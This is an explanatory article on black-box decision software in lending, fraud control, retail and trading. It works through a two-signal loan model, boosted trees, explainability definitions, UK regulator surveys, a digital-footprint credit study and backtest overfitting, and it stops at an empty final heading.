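# Decision Software in Companies and Banks Whose Recommendations People Cannot Explain

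## The software and the decisions it advises on

A decision-support system is software that recommends a decision, which a person or a firm's own process then accepts or rejects. Banks use these systems to help decide whom to lend to and which payments to stop. The systems also help insurers set premiums, retailers decide how much stock to send to each shop, and fund managers choose what to buy and sell. Lenders have scored applicants with statistical formulas for decades, so the practice predates the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI).

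Each system uses a model, which is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Some models are simple enough to check by hand. With others, called black-box models, people cannot follow how the inputs produce the output, either because the process is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. Staff who work with a black-box model sometimes get a recommendation that surprises them and later proves right, though nobody can say what it was based on. Regulators and researchers disagree about when a firm should act on such a recommendation.

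There is no agreed line between ordinary statistics and AI. Financial regulators tend to favour the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Broad definitions may include basic statistical models that the industry has used for many years, as Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks).

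### From an application to a decision

In a simple example, a lender receives an application for a personal loan. The software first gathers data from the application form and from a credit reference agency, a company that keeps files on people's borrowing. Real models may use hundreds of inputs, but the model in this example uses two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has used most of their credit card limit ("high card use") and whether their credit record is short ("short history").

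The model turns the two answers into a score, here the probability that the applicant will default, that is, fail to repay. It does so from patterns in past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. There are only four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Predicted default | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | 16% | 4% | Lend |
| High card use only | 64% | 8% | Lend |
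| Short history only | 4% | 6% | Lend |
| Both | 16% | 20% | Refuse |

Among applicants, 80% have high card use and 20% have a short history. The two are independent, so 16% (0.8 × 0.2) have both, and the other shares are calculated the same way. Weighting each prediction by its share gives an average of 9.2% (0.16 × 4 + 0.64 × 8 + 0.04 × 6 + 0.16 × 20).

The software needs a threshold to turn a probability into a recommendation, and this lender has set it to recommend refusal above 10%. The threshold comes from the lender's finances, not from the inside of the model. If a loan earns £100 when the borrower repays and loses £900 when the borrower defaults, and the probability of default is p, the lender can expect to make 100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p pounds. This is zero when p is 10%. If a default cost only £300, the break-even point would be 25%, and the software would recommend lending to everyone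 in the table based on the same predictions.

Suppose the applicant has both signs. The prediction is 20% and the advice is to refuse. A loan officer might well find this odd. High card use alone raises the prediction by four percentage points and a short history alone raises it by two, so she might expect the pair to raise it from 4% to 10%, which is still within the limit. The model can learn the effect of the combination from the record of past loans, without anyone at the lender writing a rule for it.

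The officer can accept the software's recommendation or override it, and she may have good reason to override it. Perhaps the applicant's credit history is short only because he moved from another country last year, and the agency's file omits the twenty years he spent borrowing and repaying there. But the outcome of this one loan will not tell her much about whether the model was right. Even if its 20% estimate is exactly correct, four in five such applicants would repay, so an officer who overrides the advice and lends will usually be repaid.

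The model in this example fits in a four-row table so that readers can follow the arithmetic, but real black-box models are too large for that. The officer in the example sees only the 20% and the word "refuse".

### Advice and automated decisions

In an automated decision, the software's output takes effect without anyone stepping in, as when a bank's system blocks a card payment. Advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. Many arrangements combine the two. A lender might let the software approve applicants whose estimated risk of default is below 5%, refuse those above 30%, and send the rest to an officer.

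The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, survey the UK financial industry about its use of AI every few years. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of the AI uses that firms reported involved some degree of automated decision-making. Firms classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions alone but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

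The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), also covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions while people remained responsible for deciding on them and carrying them out. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Even with planned uses included, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

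These percentages describe how firms have set up their systems, not who decides in practice. An officer might see 500 recommendations a month and override two. The other 498 applicants get the result they would have gotten without her, yet the firm can truthfully report that a human makes every decision.

An officer who accepts nearly all of a model's recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny, or may be reading every file with care and working with a very good model. The difference appears only when the advice is bad, because the careful officer would notice and has the time and authority to refuse it. The FCA seems to have this distinction in mind. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the good practices the FCA published in October 2026 included "meaningful human oversight, rather than treating it as a box-ticking exercise". To know which kind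 of oversight it has, a firm needs to look beyond its organisation chart at how often staff override the model and what happens when they do.

### Four families of model

The oldest family is the points-based scorecard, typically used in lending. A scorecard assigns points to an applicant's characteristics, and a clerk can add them up on paper. The lender knows from experience what default rate goes with each total. In a basic scorecard, the points for one characteristic do not depend on the others, which makes the scorecard easy to read but also limits it. Lenders commonly fit the points so that they add up on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment) instead of in plain percentages. On that scale, the single-sign predictions in the table, 8% and 6%, combine to about 11.8%, which is over the threshold but far below 20%. The lender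 could add a separate line for applicants with both signs, but somebody would first have to suspect that the combination mattered.

Boosted decision trees find such combinations without that prompting. A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in a number. For example, if card use is high and the history is short, the tree predicts 20%. Boosting means building one tree, then repeatedly fitting a new tree to the errors that remain, often for hundreds of rounds. The final prediction is the sum of all the trees. Each tree can be as readable as a scorecard, but nobody can keep track of the whole sum. A bank can use such a model for fraud control, scoring each card payment on its amount, the hour, the type of merchant and the distance from the last purchase, and holding the payments that score highest. Gradient boosting, the standard version of the method, was by far the most common type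 of model in the 2024 survey, with 32% of all reported uses.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the result through a simple curve to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on past cases. A network may have thousands of weights or many billions, and usually no single weight stands for anything a person could name. A retailer might feed a network the past sales of every product in every shop, along with prices, holidays and the weather, to forecast next week's demand. The stock system then works out a quantity to send, rather than comparing a score with a threshold as the lender's system does, and the shop manager sees a recommendation for 340 umbrellas.

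Language models are very large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They write by making this prediction repeatedly. An investment firm can give one a company's accounts and a year of news and ask whether to buy the shares. The input is text, without the fixed list of features found on a loan application. The output is also text and can include fluent reasons for the recommendation, but these may not be what produced it.

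Language models have spread quickly. In 2024, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) made up 17% of reported uses of AI in UK finance. In 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's summary, generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories differ slightly, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The figures also don't measure how many decisions each system affects. A single fraud model may score every payment a bank handles, while a dozen writing assistants may not advise on any important decisions. When Crisanto and colleagues looked at banks and insurers in late 2024, they found relatively limited use of generative AI in high-risk activities and customer-facing services.

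### Explainability and interpretability

A model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to trace how it reaches each output. Explainability is looser. It is the extent to which somebody can explain a model's output to a human by any means, including a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run. A short scorecard is interpretable, and its outputs are easy to explain. A sum of 600 trees is not interpretable, but a bank may still be able to offer some explanation of its outputs.

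Official bodies do not keep to this usage or share another. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several definitions of explainability and concludes that none is agreed. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, asks how far bank personnel can reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes. The OECD focuses on the people affected by the outcome, who should get information that is easy to understand. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

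Interpretability is no better defined. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it as related to explainability, though many consider the two distinct. They cite IBM, which uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for giving reasons for its output. By IBM's usage, the Prudential Regulation Authority's definition of explainability sounds much more like interpretability.

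Suppose the lender's analysts have studied the model closely and understand why it gives 20% for people with both signs, but the lender tells a refused applicant only that he did not meet its criteria. The system could then pass the Comptroller's test and fail the OECD's. The reverse can happen when an applicant gets a clear and friendly account that no analyst has checked against the model.

The FCA has accepted that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator's position is that consumers should know when a firm is using AI, what role it plays, its limitations and what they can do if something goes wrong. A firm could tell consumers all of this without being able to explain why the model gave one applicant 20%.

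### What firms say about their own understanding

In a 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% were already using AI. Among those using it or planning to within three years, 34% claimed "complete understanding" and 46% only "partial understanding". The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside, which firms understood less well than the ones they had built. A third of all reported uses came from third parties.

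Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explainability method, though far fewer said they completely understood their AI. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence, and Shapley values (64%), which divide a single output among the inputs.

These answers need some caution because they are self-assessments and "understanding" can mean at least two things. A data scientist may know gradient boosting well enough to program it from scratch and still have no idea why it gave a particular applicant 20%. A firm that claims complete understanding might mean only that it knows the method.

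The 2026 edition, published on 26 October, had 196 respondents, 86% of whom used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that comparison with 2024 needs care, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, and most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that answered in full. The published summaries give no new figure for "complete" or "partial" understanding, so we can't tell whether the 34% has risen or fallen. They do report that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers.

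Most firms relied on the supplier's assurances for the systems they had bought. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements even for third-party systems they rated as highly material, meaning those with the most effect on the business or its customers. Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems in the survey but 53% of the highly material ones. Firms understand bought-in systems least, and if the lender in the example had bought its model, it might never have seen the four-row table, only a percentage for each applicant and the seller's contractual assurances.

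## How a model comes to give advice nobody expected

In the loan example, the prediction rises to 20% when an applicant has both high card use and a short credit history, while the loan officer expected about 10%. Boosted trees reach the higher figure by sorting past loans one question at a time.

### How trees find a combination

Suppose the lender has 10,000 past loans, with the same mix of borrowers as before. Of these, 920 ended in default, so the software starts by predicting a 9.2% chance of default for everyone. That is too high for three of the four groups and 10.8 percentage points too low for borrowers with both signs, who defaulted 20% of the time.

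The software now builds a tree to predict these errors. It tries each question and keeps the one that reduces the squared errors most. Splitting borrowers by card use gives groups with default rates of 10.4% and 4.4%, while splitting them by length of history gives 17.2% and 7.2%. Both questions split the loans 80 to 20, so the software puts length of history first in the tree because the gap in default rates is wider.

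Next it adds a second question on each side of the split. Card use separates borrowers with a short history into groups at 6% and 20%, but the rest into groups at only 4% and 8%. The tree can therefore represent the combination by giving card use a large effect on one side and a small one on the other.

Boosting software usually applies only part of each correction, to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. If it applies a tenth, the prediction for borrowers with both signs rises from 9.2% to 10.3% after one tree, already over the lender's 10% limit. Each further tree closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the prediction reaches 16.2% after ten trees and 19.9% after fifty.

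If each tree tests only one sign, their sum gives each sign the same effect on everybody, as a basic scorecard does, however many trees the software adds together. The table compares the results of the two kinds of tree.

| Applicant | Past loans | Defaults | One-question trees | Two-question trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | 1,600 | 64 | 2.4% | 4% |
| High card use only | 6,400 | 512 | 8.4% | 8% |
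| Short history only | 400 | 24 | 12.4% | 6% |
| Both | 1,600 | 320 | 18.4% | 20% |

(The example measures errors in plain percentages. Lending software usually works on the log-odds scale, but the search for questions is much the same.)

The one-question trees give nearly right estimates for borrowers with both a short history and high card use, because most people with a short history also have high card use. But they greatly overestimate the risk for the small group with only a short history, so the lender would refuse people who default just 6% of the time.

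A lender might have 300 inputs, which make 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. No analyst could propose them all, and the software doesn't check them all either. It looks for one good question at a time, so it can miss a pair of inputs that matter only in combination.

The trees contain no reason for the jump. It may have occurred because people with long records have already shown they can manage high balances and newcomers haven't, but the software would have produced the same 20% if most of those loans had come through one careless broker.

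### Features without names

The trees at least work with inputs that people chose and named, but some newer systems learn from raw payment histories. In a typical design, engineers hide part of a history, such as the next payment, and train a neural network to predict it. The network learns to turn each payment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar payments. A second model then uses the embeddings to predict fraud or default.

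Nobody decides what each number in the list stands for. One number might rise with a combination of the hour, the type of shop and the card's country that has no name. An analyst can look at the payments that score highest on it and guess at a label, but that label is not part of the network's calculation.

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced a system of this kind in May 2025 and said it had trained the network on tens of billions of transactions. A second model reads sequences of the embeddings this network produces to detect card testing, in which fraudsters try stolen card numbers to see which still work. By Stripe's own figures, the detection rate for such attacks on large customers rose from 59% to 97%. That rate does not show how many legitimate payments the system also flagged.

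The Dutch central bank (DNB) and the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) wrote in a 2024 report, *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision*, that when hundreds of parameters contribute to a result, there may be no clear data point that explains why a lender refused someone. The model may also have inferred information the lender never gave it, for example by treating payments for medical treatment as a sign of poor health.

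### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see into systems that classify or rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Sometimes a company or a state deliberately keeps the workings secret. Sometimes the people looking lack the technical knowledge to understand them. And sometimes the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it operates prevent even an expert with full access from following it.

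The same lender can run into all of these. If it buys the four-row table in the example from a supplier that won't disclose the contents, the model is opaque because of secrecy. A branch manager who gets the program's source code may lack the expertise to read it. A data scientist who built a model of 600 trees, each two questions deep, has both the code and the training, but the model contains up to 1,800 questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once.

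An explanation tool helps most when people lack the expertise to understand the model. It can turn an output into a sentence such as "the short credit history raised this applicant's risk", which the branch manager can use without learning to program. Training her or hiring someone who can already read the model would also work.

When a model is complex, a tool can offer only a summary. It may list the three inputs that most influenced a prediction, but the model still contains 1,800 questions. A faithful summary may be enough for the purpose, though it will leave out most of the steps that led to the prediction.

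Tools for examining a model mostly cannot overcome a supplier's secrecy. Some need only inputs and outputs, so a bank could test a supplier's model by running thousands of invented applicants through it. But this won't reveal what data the supplier trained the model on or why it chose the design. Only the supplier can disclose that, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that suppliers may be reluctant to do so for commercial reasons.

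### Surprising, unexplained, unexplainable or wrong

People who distrust a recommendation and call it inexplicable may mean several things. The recommendation may only be surprising, which depends on what they expected as much as on the model. An officer who had watched many new borrowers struggle with card debt would not have been surprised by the 20%.

Advice is unexplained if nobody has yet found the reason for it, but "the reason" can mean either why the model produced the advice or why the pattern in its data exists. For example, a lender may know that its model put a borrower's risk of default at 20% because 320 of 1,600 similar borrowers defaulted, but have no idea why so many of them did.

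Calling a recommendation unexplainable makes the stronger claim that no account short enough for a person to follow would be faithful to what the model did. Few systems are unexplainable for every purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree, where the acceptable level depends on the context and on who is asking. A fraud analyst may need to know only that the card's country mattered, while a refused borrower may want to know what to change.

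Outcomes determine whether advice is wrong. A prediction of 20% is wrong if people who receive it default at a different rate over many loans. Even when the prediction is right, the advice to refuse can be wrong if the lender has set its threshold badly. Wrong advice may also be easy to explain. The one-question trees lead to refusals for people with only a short history because a short history adds a fixed amount to everyone's predicted risk. Any officer could follow that reasoning, but acting on it would lose the lender good customers.

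### The digital footprint study

A study of online shoppers shows that a model can be readable while its patterns remain puzzling. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) examines 270,399 purchases over €100 from a German furniture website between October 2015 and December 2016. The site ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay, in effect a small loan. If a customer still hadn't paid after three reminders, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, which counted as a default in the study. About 1% of purchases ended in default.

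For 254,808 of the purchases, the shop had a credit bureau score based on bank debts, past payments and similar records. It also had a "digital footprint", ten facts that a website can collect almost for free when someone visits and orders. These include the customer's device, email provider and hour of purchase, and whether the customer mistyped their email address.

The researchers used logistic regression, which adds up a fixed effect for each fact on the log-odds scale. This is close to a scorecard, and anyone can read the effects from a table. They measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen customer who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid, so random guessing would score 50%.

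The credit bureau score alone reached 68.3% and the footprint alone 69.6%. Together they reached 73.6%, because they carried largely different information (the correlation between them was only about 10%). The drafts say that the footprint equals or exceeds the bureau score. The abstract of the paper Berg and colleagues published in 2020 says only that the footprint matches the score, which is a fairer description of a 1.3-point gap.

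These results could have come from fitting the models too closely to one set of customers. To check, the researchers fitted each of the three models to a random half of the purchases, predicted the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Each model's AUC fell by less than a point. A model fitted to purchases from October to February also worked about as well on those from August to December. For customers with no bureau score, an earlier draft by Berg and colleagues gives an AUC of 68.8% on purchases not used to fit the model.

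The sample leaves out the customers who looked most likely to default, because the shop was already using the footprint and the bureau score to refuse payment by invoice when the predicted default rate exceeded 10%, a limit based on its profit margins. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, called the evidence convincing but raised sample selection and the relevance to longer-term loans as minor issues.

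The researchers had some indirect evidence on longer loans. They followed customers who returned to the shop, typically more than a year later. When the footprint had predicted a default rate one percentage point higher than the bureau score did, the customer's bureau score (out of 100) later fell by about 0.75 points. The effect shrank to 0.28 points once they allowed for the starting score.

The shop's own results also improved. In October 2015, it added the footprint to the bureau score it already used for larger purchases and customers unknown to a basic credit check. Defaults in this group fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, a drop of about 36% (the draft gives 42%, which doesn't match its own figures). The share of customers accepted rose from 39.0% to 40.1%. This is a before-and-after comparison rather than an experiment, though the drop in defaults was similar with controls for time trends,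 purchase type and region.

### Which of the patterns have an explanation

Berg and colleagues suggest reasons for most of the patterns. The table gives the main ones for customers with a bureau score.

| Customers | Default rate | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94% | |
| Typing error in email address | 5.09% | Less concern for reputation |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% | Weaker self-control |
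| Yahoo address | 1.96% | Free, mostly outdated service |
| Android device | 1.79% | Less affluent than iPhone owners |
| Arrived through a paid advert | 1.11% | Tempted into buying |
| Apple iOS device | 1.07% | More affluent |
| Came from a linking site, such as price comparison | 0.64% | Less impulsive |
| T-Online address | 0.51% | Customers of a premium internet provider |

The income explanations have the best support, because other research had found that owning an Apple iOS device is one of the best predictors of a high income in the United States. But income doesn't account for most of the footprint's predictive power. A model using only the facts that cost money to change, such as the device or a paid email account, had an AUC of 61.0%, compared with 67.2% for a model using only the other facts.

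The explanations for those other facts are much weaker. The researchers had no data on customers' finances, so they couldn't test how much of each pattern came from income and how much from character. They cite research on companies named after their founders to support the idea that people with their own name in their email address care more about reputation, but that research is weak evidence about email addresses. Someone who buys at night may lack self-control or may be a nurse who has just finished a shift.

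Some customers who mistyped their email address might have defaulted because they never received the shop's first reminder, which was sent only by email. The researchers don't discuss this possibility. It can't explain the whole difference in defaults, because later reminders also went by letter, but if it explains part of it, the shop could reduce defaults by asking people to confirm their email address.

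Fraud offers a better explanation for why numbers in an email address predict default. Fraudsters reportedly create many addresses at once by adding consecutive numbers to the same string of letters, and the addresses in the fraud cases did contain more numbers. But the footprint still predicted default with the fraud cases excluded.

One result resembles the jump in the loan example, but most of it can be explained without any special effect from combining the two facts. Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted 4.30% of the time, more than twice the rate for either group alone. If each fact multiplied the average risk by its own factor, the rate for both together would be about 3.7% (1.79 × 1.96 ÷ 0.94). The researchers say only that each group they compared had at least 1,000 purchases, and chance could easily produce the remaining difference in a group of that size.

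The footprint model is surprising in places, and some of its patterns are unexplained, but a clerk could work out any customer's score with a pocket calculator. The model also wasn't wrong over the period studied. A bank that replaced it with boosted trees might gain some accuracy, but would then have to explain how the trees produce a score as well as why the patterns exist.

### The "plausible and intuitive" rule

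European law requires more than accuracy from some banking models. Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The international Basel standards let some banks use their own models to calculate how much. The EU applies these standards through its Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 179 of which requires the models' estimates to be "plausible and intuitive".

DNB and AFM point out that AI can produce results that are not immediately intuitive but estimate credit exposure better than a traditional approach. They conclude that the rules will need to be clarified, or possibly changed, before banks can use certain types of AI for this purpose.

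The two authorities give no example and do not measure how much better such estimates are. For this point they cite a 2021 discussion paper by the European Banking Authority rather than a finding of their own. According to DNB, they spoke with several banks, payment institutions, insurers and pension administrators while preparing the report.

The effect of requiring a result to be intuitive depends on when people judge it. If a banker has to expect the result beforehand, the rule excludes every discovery, including the 20% in the loan example. If an expert only has to find it reasonable after studying it, the 20% would probably pass, but so would nearly any result that somebody can invent a story to explain, and the footprint study shows how readily people invent such stories. The rule would then offer little protection against patterns that arose by chance.

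Some requirements concern whether staff understand the model, rather than whether the patterns it uses are intuitive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2001 warning from the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, about banks' own ratings of credit risk. The committee said that a "black box" which staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the estimates. A scorecard with an extra line for typing errors would fully satisfy that concern, but its use of typing errors might not be intuitive. Boosted trees that use only ordinary information, such as income and missed payments, could rely on intuitive patterns and still be hard for staff to understand.

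The rules haven't kept machine learning out altogether. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate capital for credit risk. Article 179 covers only capital models, so it would not stop a shop or a bank from considering typing errors when deciding whom to accept.

### Trading on signals nobody understood

Investment firms face no such rule when they choose what to buy, and at least one, Renaissance Technologies, has deliberately traded on patterns it could not explain. The mathematician James Simons founded the hedge fund firm. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, describes how its researchers searched price records for signals, or patterns that had tended to come before a rise or fall.

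In Zuckerman's account, most firms of this type drop a signal if they can't think of a reasonable hypothesis for it, but Renaissance would trade on such a signal if the statistical evidence was strong enough. By 1997, more than half the signals its researchers were finding were ones they could not fully understand.

These signals had simple formulas. One executive gave Zuckerman the example of trading volume divided by the price change three days earlier. The firm did not know why this should predict anything, but people there still judged whether a signal was too implausible to use. The same executive said that Renaissance would not have used a rule that shares do better when their ticker symbols begin with A.

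The firm also had a reason to prefer unexplained signals. If a strong signal made obvious sense, competitors would probably have found it already, and their trading would have removed the profit. Lenders have no similar reason to favour unexplained signals, because a borrower with high card use and a short history is just as risky when every bank knows about the pattern.

Searching this way is risky because some patterns will pass any test by luck. If researchers try 10,000 worthless signals and each has a 1% chance of passing, about 100 will pass. A sensible hypothesis helps to rule these out, and a firm without one needs stronger evidence from the data. The fund's famous profits are not enough to show which signals were real, because it traded on many at once.

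## Whether a good track record is reason enough to follow the advice

Renaissance traded on signals it could not explain because the evidence from past prices was strong. A bank or shop that follows a black-box model makes much the same argument, though seldom in full. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The model did better on past cases than the firm's alternative, such as an older model or the judgement of its staff.
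2. New cases resemble the past ones.
3. The outcome the firm measured is the one it cares about.
4. The firm knows the outcomes for every kind of case on which it takes the model's advice.
5. The pattern the model uses is one the firm may act on.

If all five are true, the firm has good reason to follow the advice, even without an explanation. But a track record is direct evidence only for the first, and the others can be false even when the record looks excellent.

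### The defence of unexplained results

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this kind of argument for computer simulations, such as models of how an epidemic spreads. No scientist could check every step of a large simulation, so nobody could justify believing the results if doing so required checking every step. Durán and Formanek base their defense on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, illustrates it with an espresso machine. After a good cup, the next one is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if a bad machine made the first cup by luck, and the customer doesn't need to know how the machine works.

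But they also expect a scientist to be able to give reasons, beyond a run of good results, for thinking the process reliable. These reasons can come from checks on the program and its results, agreement between models built in different ways, the past successes and failures of the methods, and expert knowledge. A lender could use most of these. For instance, it could compare predictions with repayments and see whether boosted trees and a neural network identify the same applicants as risky. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the approach from simulations to algorithms in general.

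One argument for relying on a track record comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Doctors have also followed convincing explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

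The alternative to a black-box model may be no easier to explain. London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals overestimate their ability to make predictions and undervalue statistical methods, which often outperform them. On this view, doctors put patients at risk when they choose a less accurate model because they can understand it, and some writers have called this preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability against that charge, arguing in part that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret even when others are more accurate.

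Most business software has weaker evidence behind it than aspirin does. Researchers can test a drug by giving it to some patients at random and withholding it from others, but a lender usually has repayment records only for the people it chose to lend to.

### The objections

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) objects that a reliable model can be right for the wrong reason. In his main example, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 using chest x-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another. The model scores well partly because it has learned to tell the collections apart, for example by the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Its successes then depend on luck.

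High accuracy can also mean very little when the outcome being predicted is rare. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will be right almost every time. At the German furniture shop in the footprint study, a model that predicted that everyone would pay would have been right about 99% of the time.

Vandenburgh also draws on a puzzle about legal evidence. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, that alone doesn't justify holding it liable for a bus crash. He concludes that people should trust a model only when its outputs could not easily have been wrong. This standard seems too strict for a lender, which makes thousands of loans and needs only its estimates of the odds to be right. It better suits an applicant, who may have only one application.

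*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) accepts that a reliable black box can justify believing a prediction. But it argues that a decision that can change someone's life, such as refusing a loan, must also be open to challenge, and somebody must answer for it. A model can't use a fact it has no input for, such as the twenty years of borrowing abroad that were missing from the applicant's file in the loan example. The paper proposes human procedures around the model rather than an explanation of how it works.

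People can still draw wrong conclusions from software that is usually right. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. They also argue that the required accuracy should rise with the stakes, so a model might be accurate enough for ordering umbrellas but not for refusing mortgages. Most users can't assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would have them rely on independent certifiers, who would need at least a description of the system's design.

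Much of this disagreement turns on whether the five premises hold in a particular firm, which the firm can investigate.

### The best of many attempts

A firm that tests many models and keeps the one with the best results will tend to overrate it, because those results are usually due partly to luck. Traders call this problem backtest overfitting. A backtest runs a trading rule on past prices, and a rule chosen for its backtest results may only fit chance patterns in those prices.

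Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 rules, all worthless. Each has a true average profit of zero, but chance makes some look good and others bad. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, estimate the best result to expect from N independent worthless rules, in standard errors, as:

(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(e × N))

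Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below with probability p. For 1,000 rules the formula gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26, close to the exact figure of 3.24. A single worthless rule would score this high less than once in 1,000 attempts, so anyone who saw only the best rule would find it very convincing.

The table also gives the results as Sharpe ratios, a common measure of trading performance. The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return typically varies from year to year. With five years of data, its standard error for a worthless rule is about 0.45 (one divided by the square root of five).

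| Worthless rules tried | Best result expected, in standard errors | Best Sharpe ratio expected over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Adding years of data reduces the effect of luck only slowly. After 1,000 attempts, the analyst would need more than ten years of prices to bring the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck below 1. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) discusses this requirement as the minimum backtest length. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that even a single rule with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data for 99.9% confidence that the result isn't noise. If the analyst applied that test to 1,000 worthless rules, there would still be a 39% chance that at least one looked profitable enough to pass.

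The usual precaution is to reserve some of the data, choose a rule using the rest, and then test it once on the reserved data. If the rule that ranked first now performs worse than the average of all the rules tried, the analyst has probably overfitted. But the reserved data are no longer a reliable test if the analyst returns to them after every failure, because they become part of the search for a rule.

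Bailey and López de Prado wrote in 2014 that computers already let analysts test millions of strategies, and language models can now write the strategies too. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes one such system and compares its results with the best expected from luck alone. It uses a simpler formula, the square root of 2 × ln N, which gives a higher threshold of 3.7 standard errors for 1,000 attempts. It concludes that the system's results are unlikely to be flukes, but acknowledges that the market could change and that the training and test periods rely on the same simulation.

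The simulation itself can introduce error. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that different testing programs can produce materially different Sharpe ratios for the same strategy, even if the strategy passes every correction for the number of attempts.

Lenders are less likely than traders to be misled by patterns that arise by chance, at least when the patterns are common. In the loan example, 320 of 1,600 borrowers with both warning signs defaulted, or 20%. If their true default rate were the 10% that the officer expected, the standard error would be 0.75 percentage points, so the observed rate is about 13 standard errors too high. Among 44,850 pairs of inputs with no predictive value, the best result would be only about 4.2 standard errors too high. A pattern found in just 30 borrowers would be much less trustworthy.

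A reason for a rule is most useful if someone has it before the search. Suppose 1% of the rules a computer generates are real, compared with 20% of the rules that analysts propose for a good reason. A test passes 80% of real rules and 1% of worthless ones. Out of 1,000 computer-generated rules, about 8 real and 10 worthless ones pass, so fewer than half of the rules that pass are real. Out of 1,000 rules proposed by analysts, 160 real and 8 worthless ones pass, so 95% are real. With enough additional years of data, a trader could tell the real rules from the worthless ones without knowing a reason for them, but may not be able to wait that long. An explanation invented after the search adds little, as with the patterns in the footprint study.

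### When new cases stop resembling old ones

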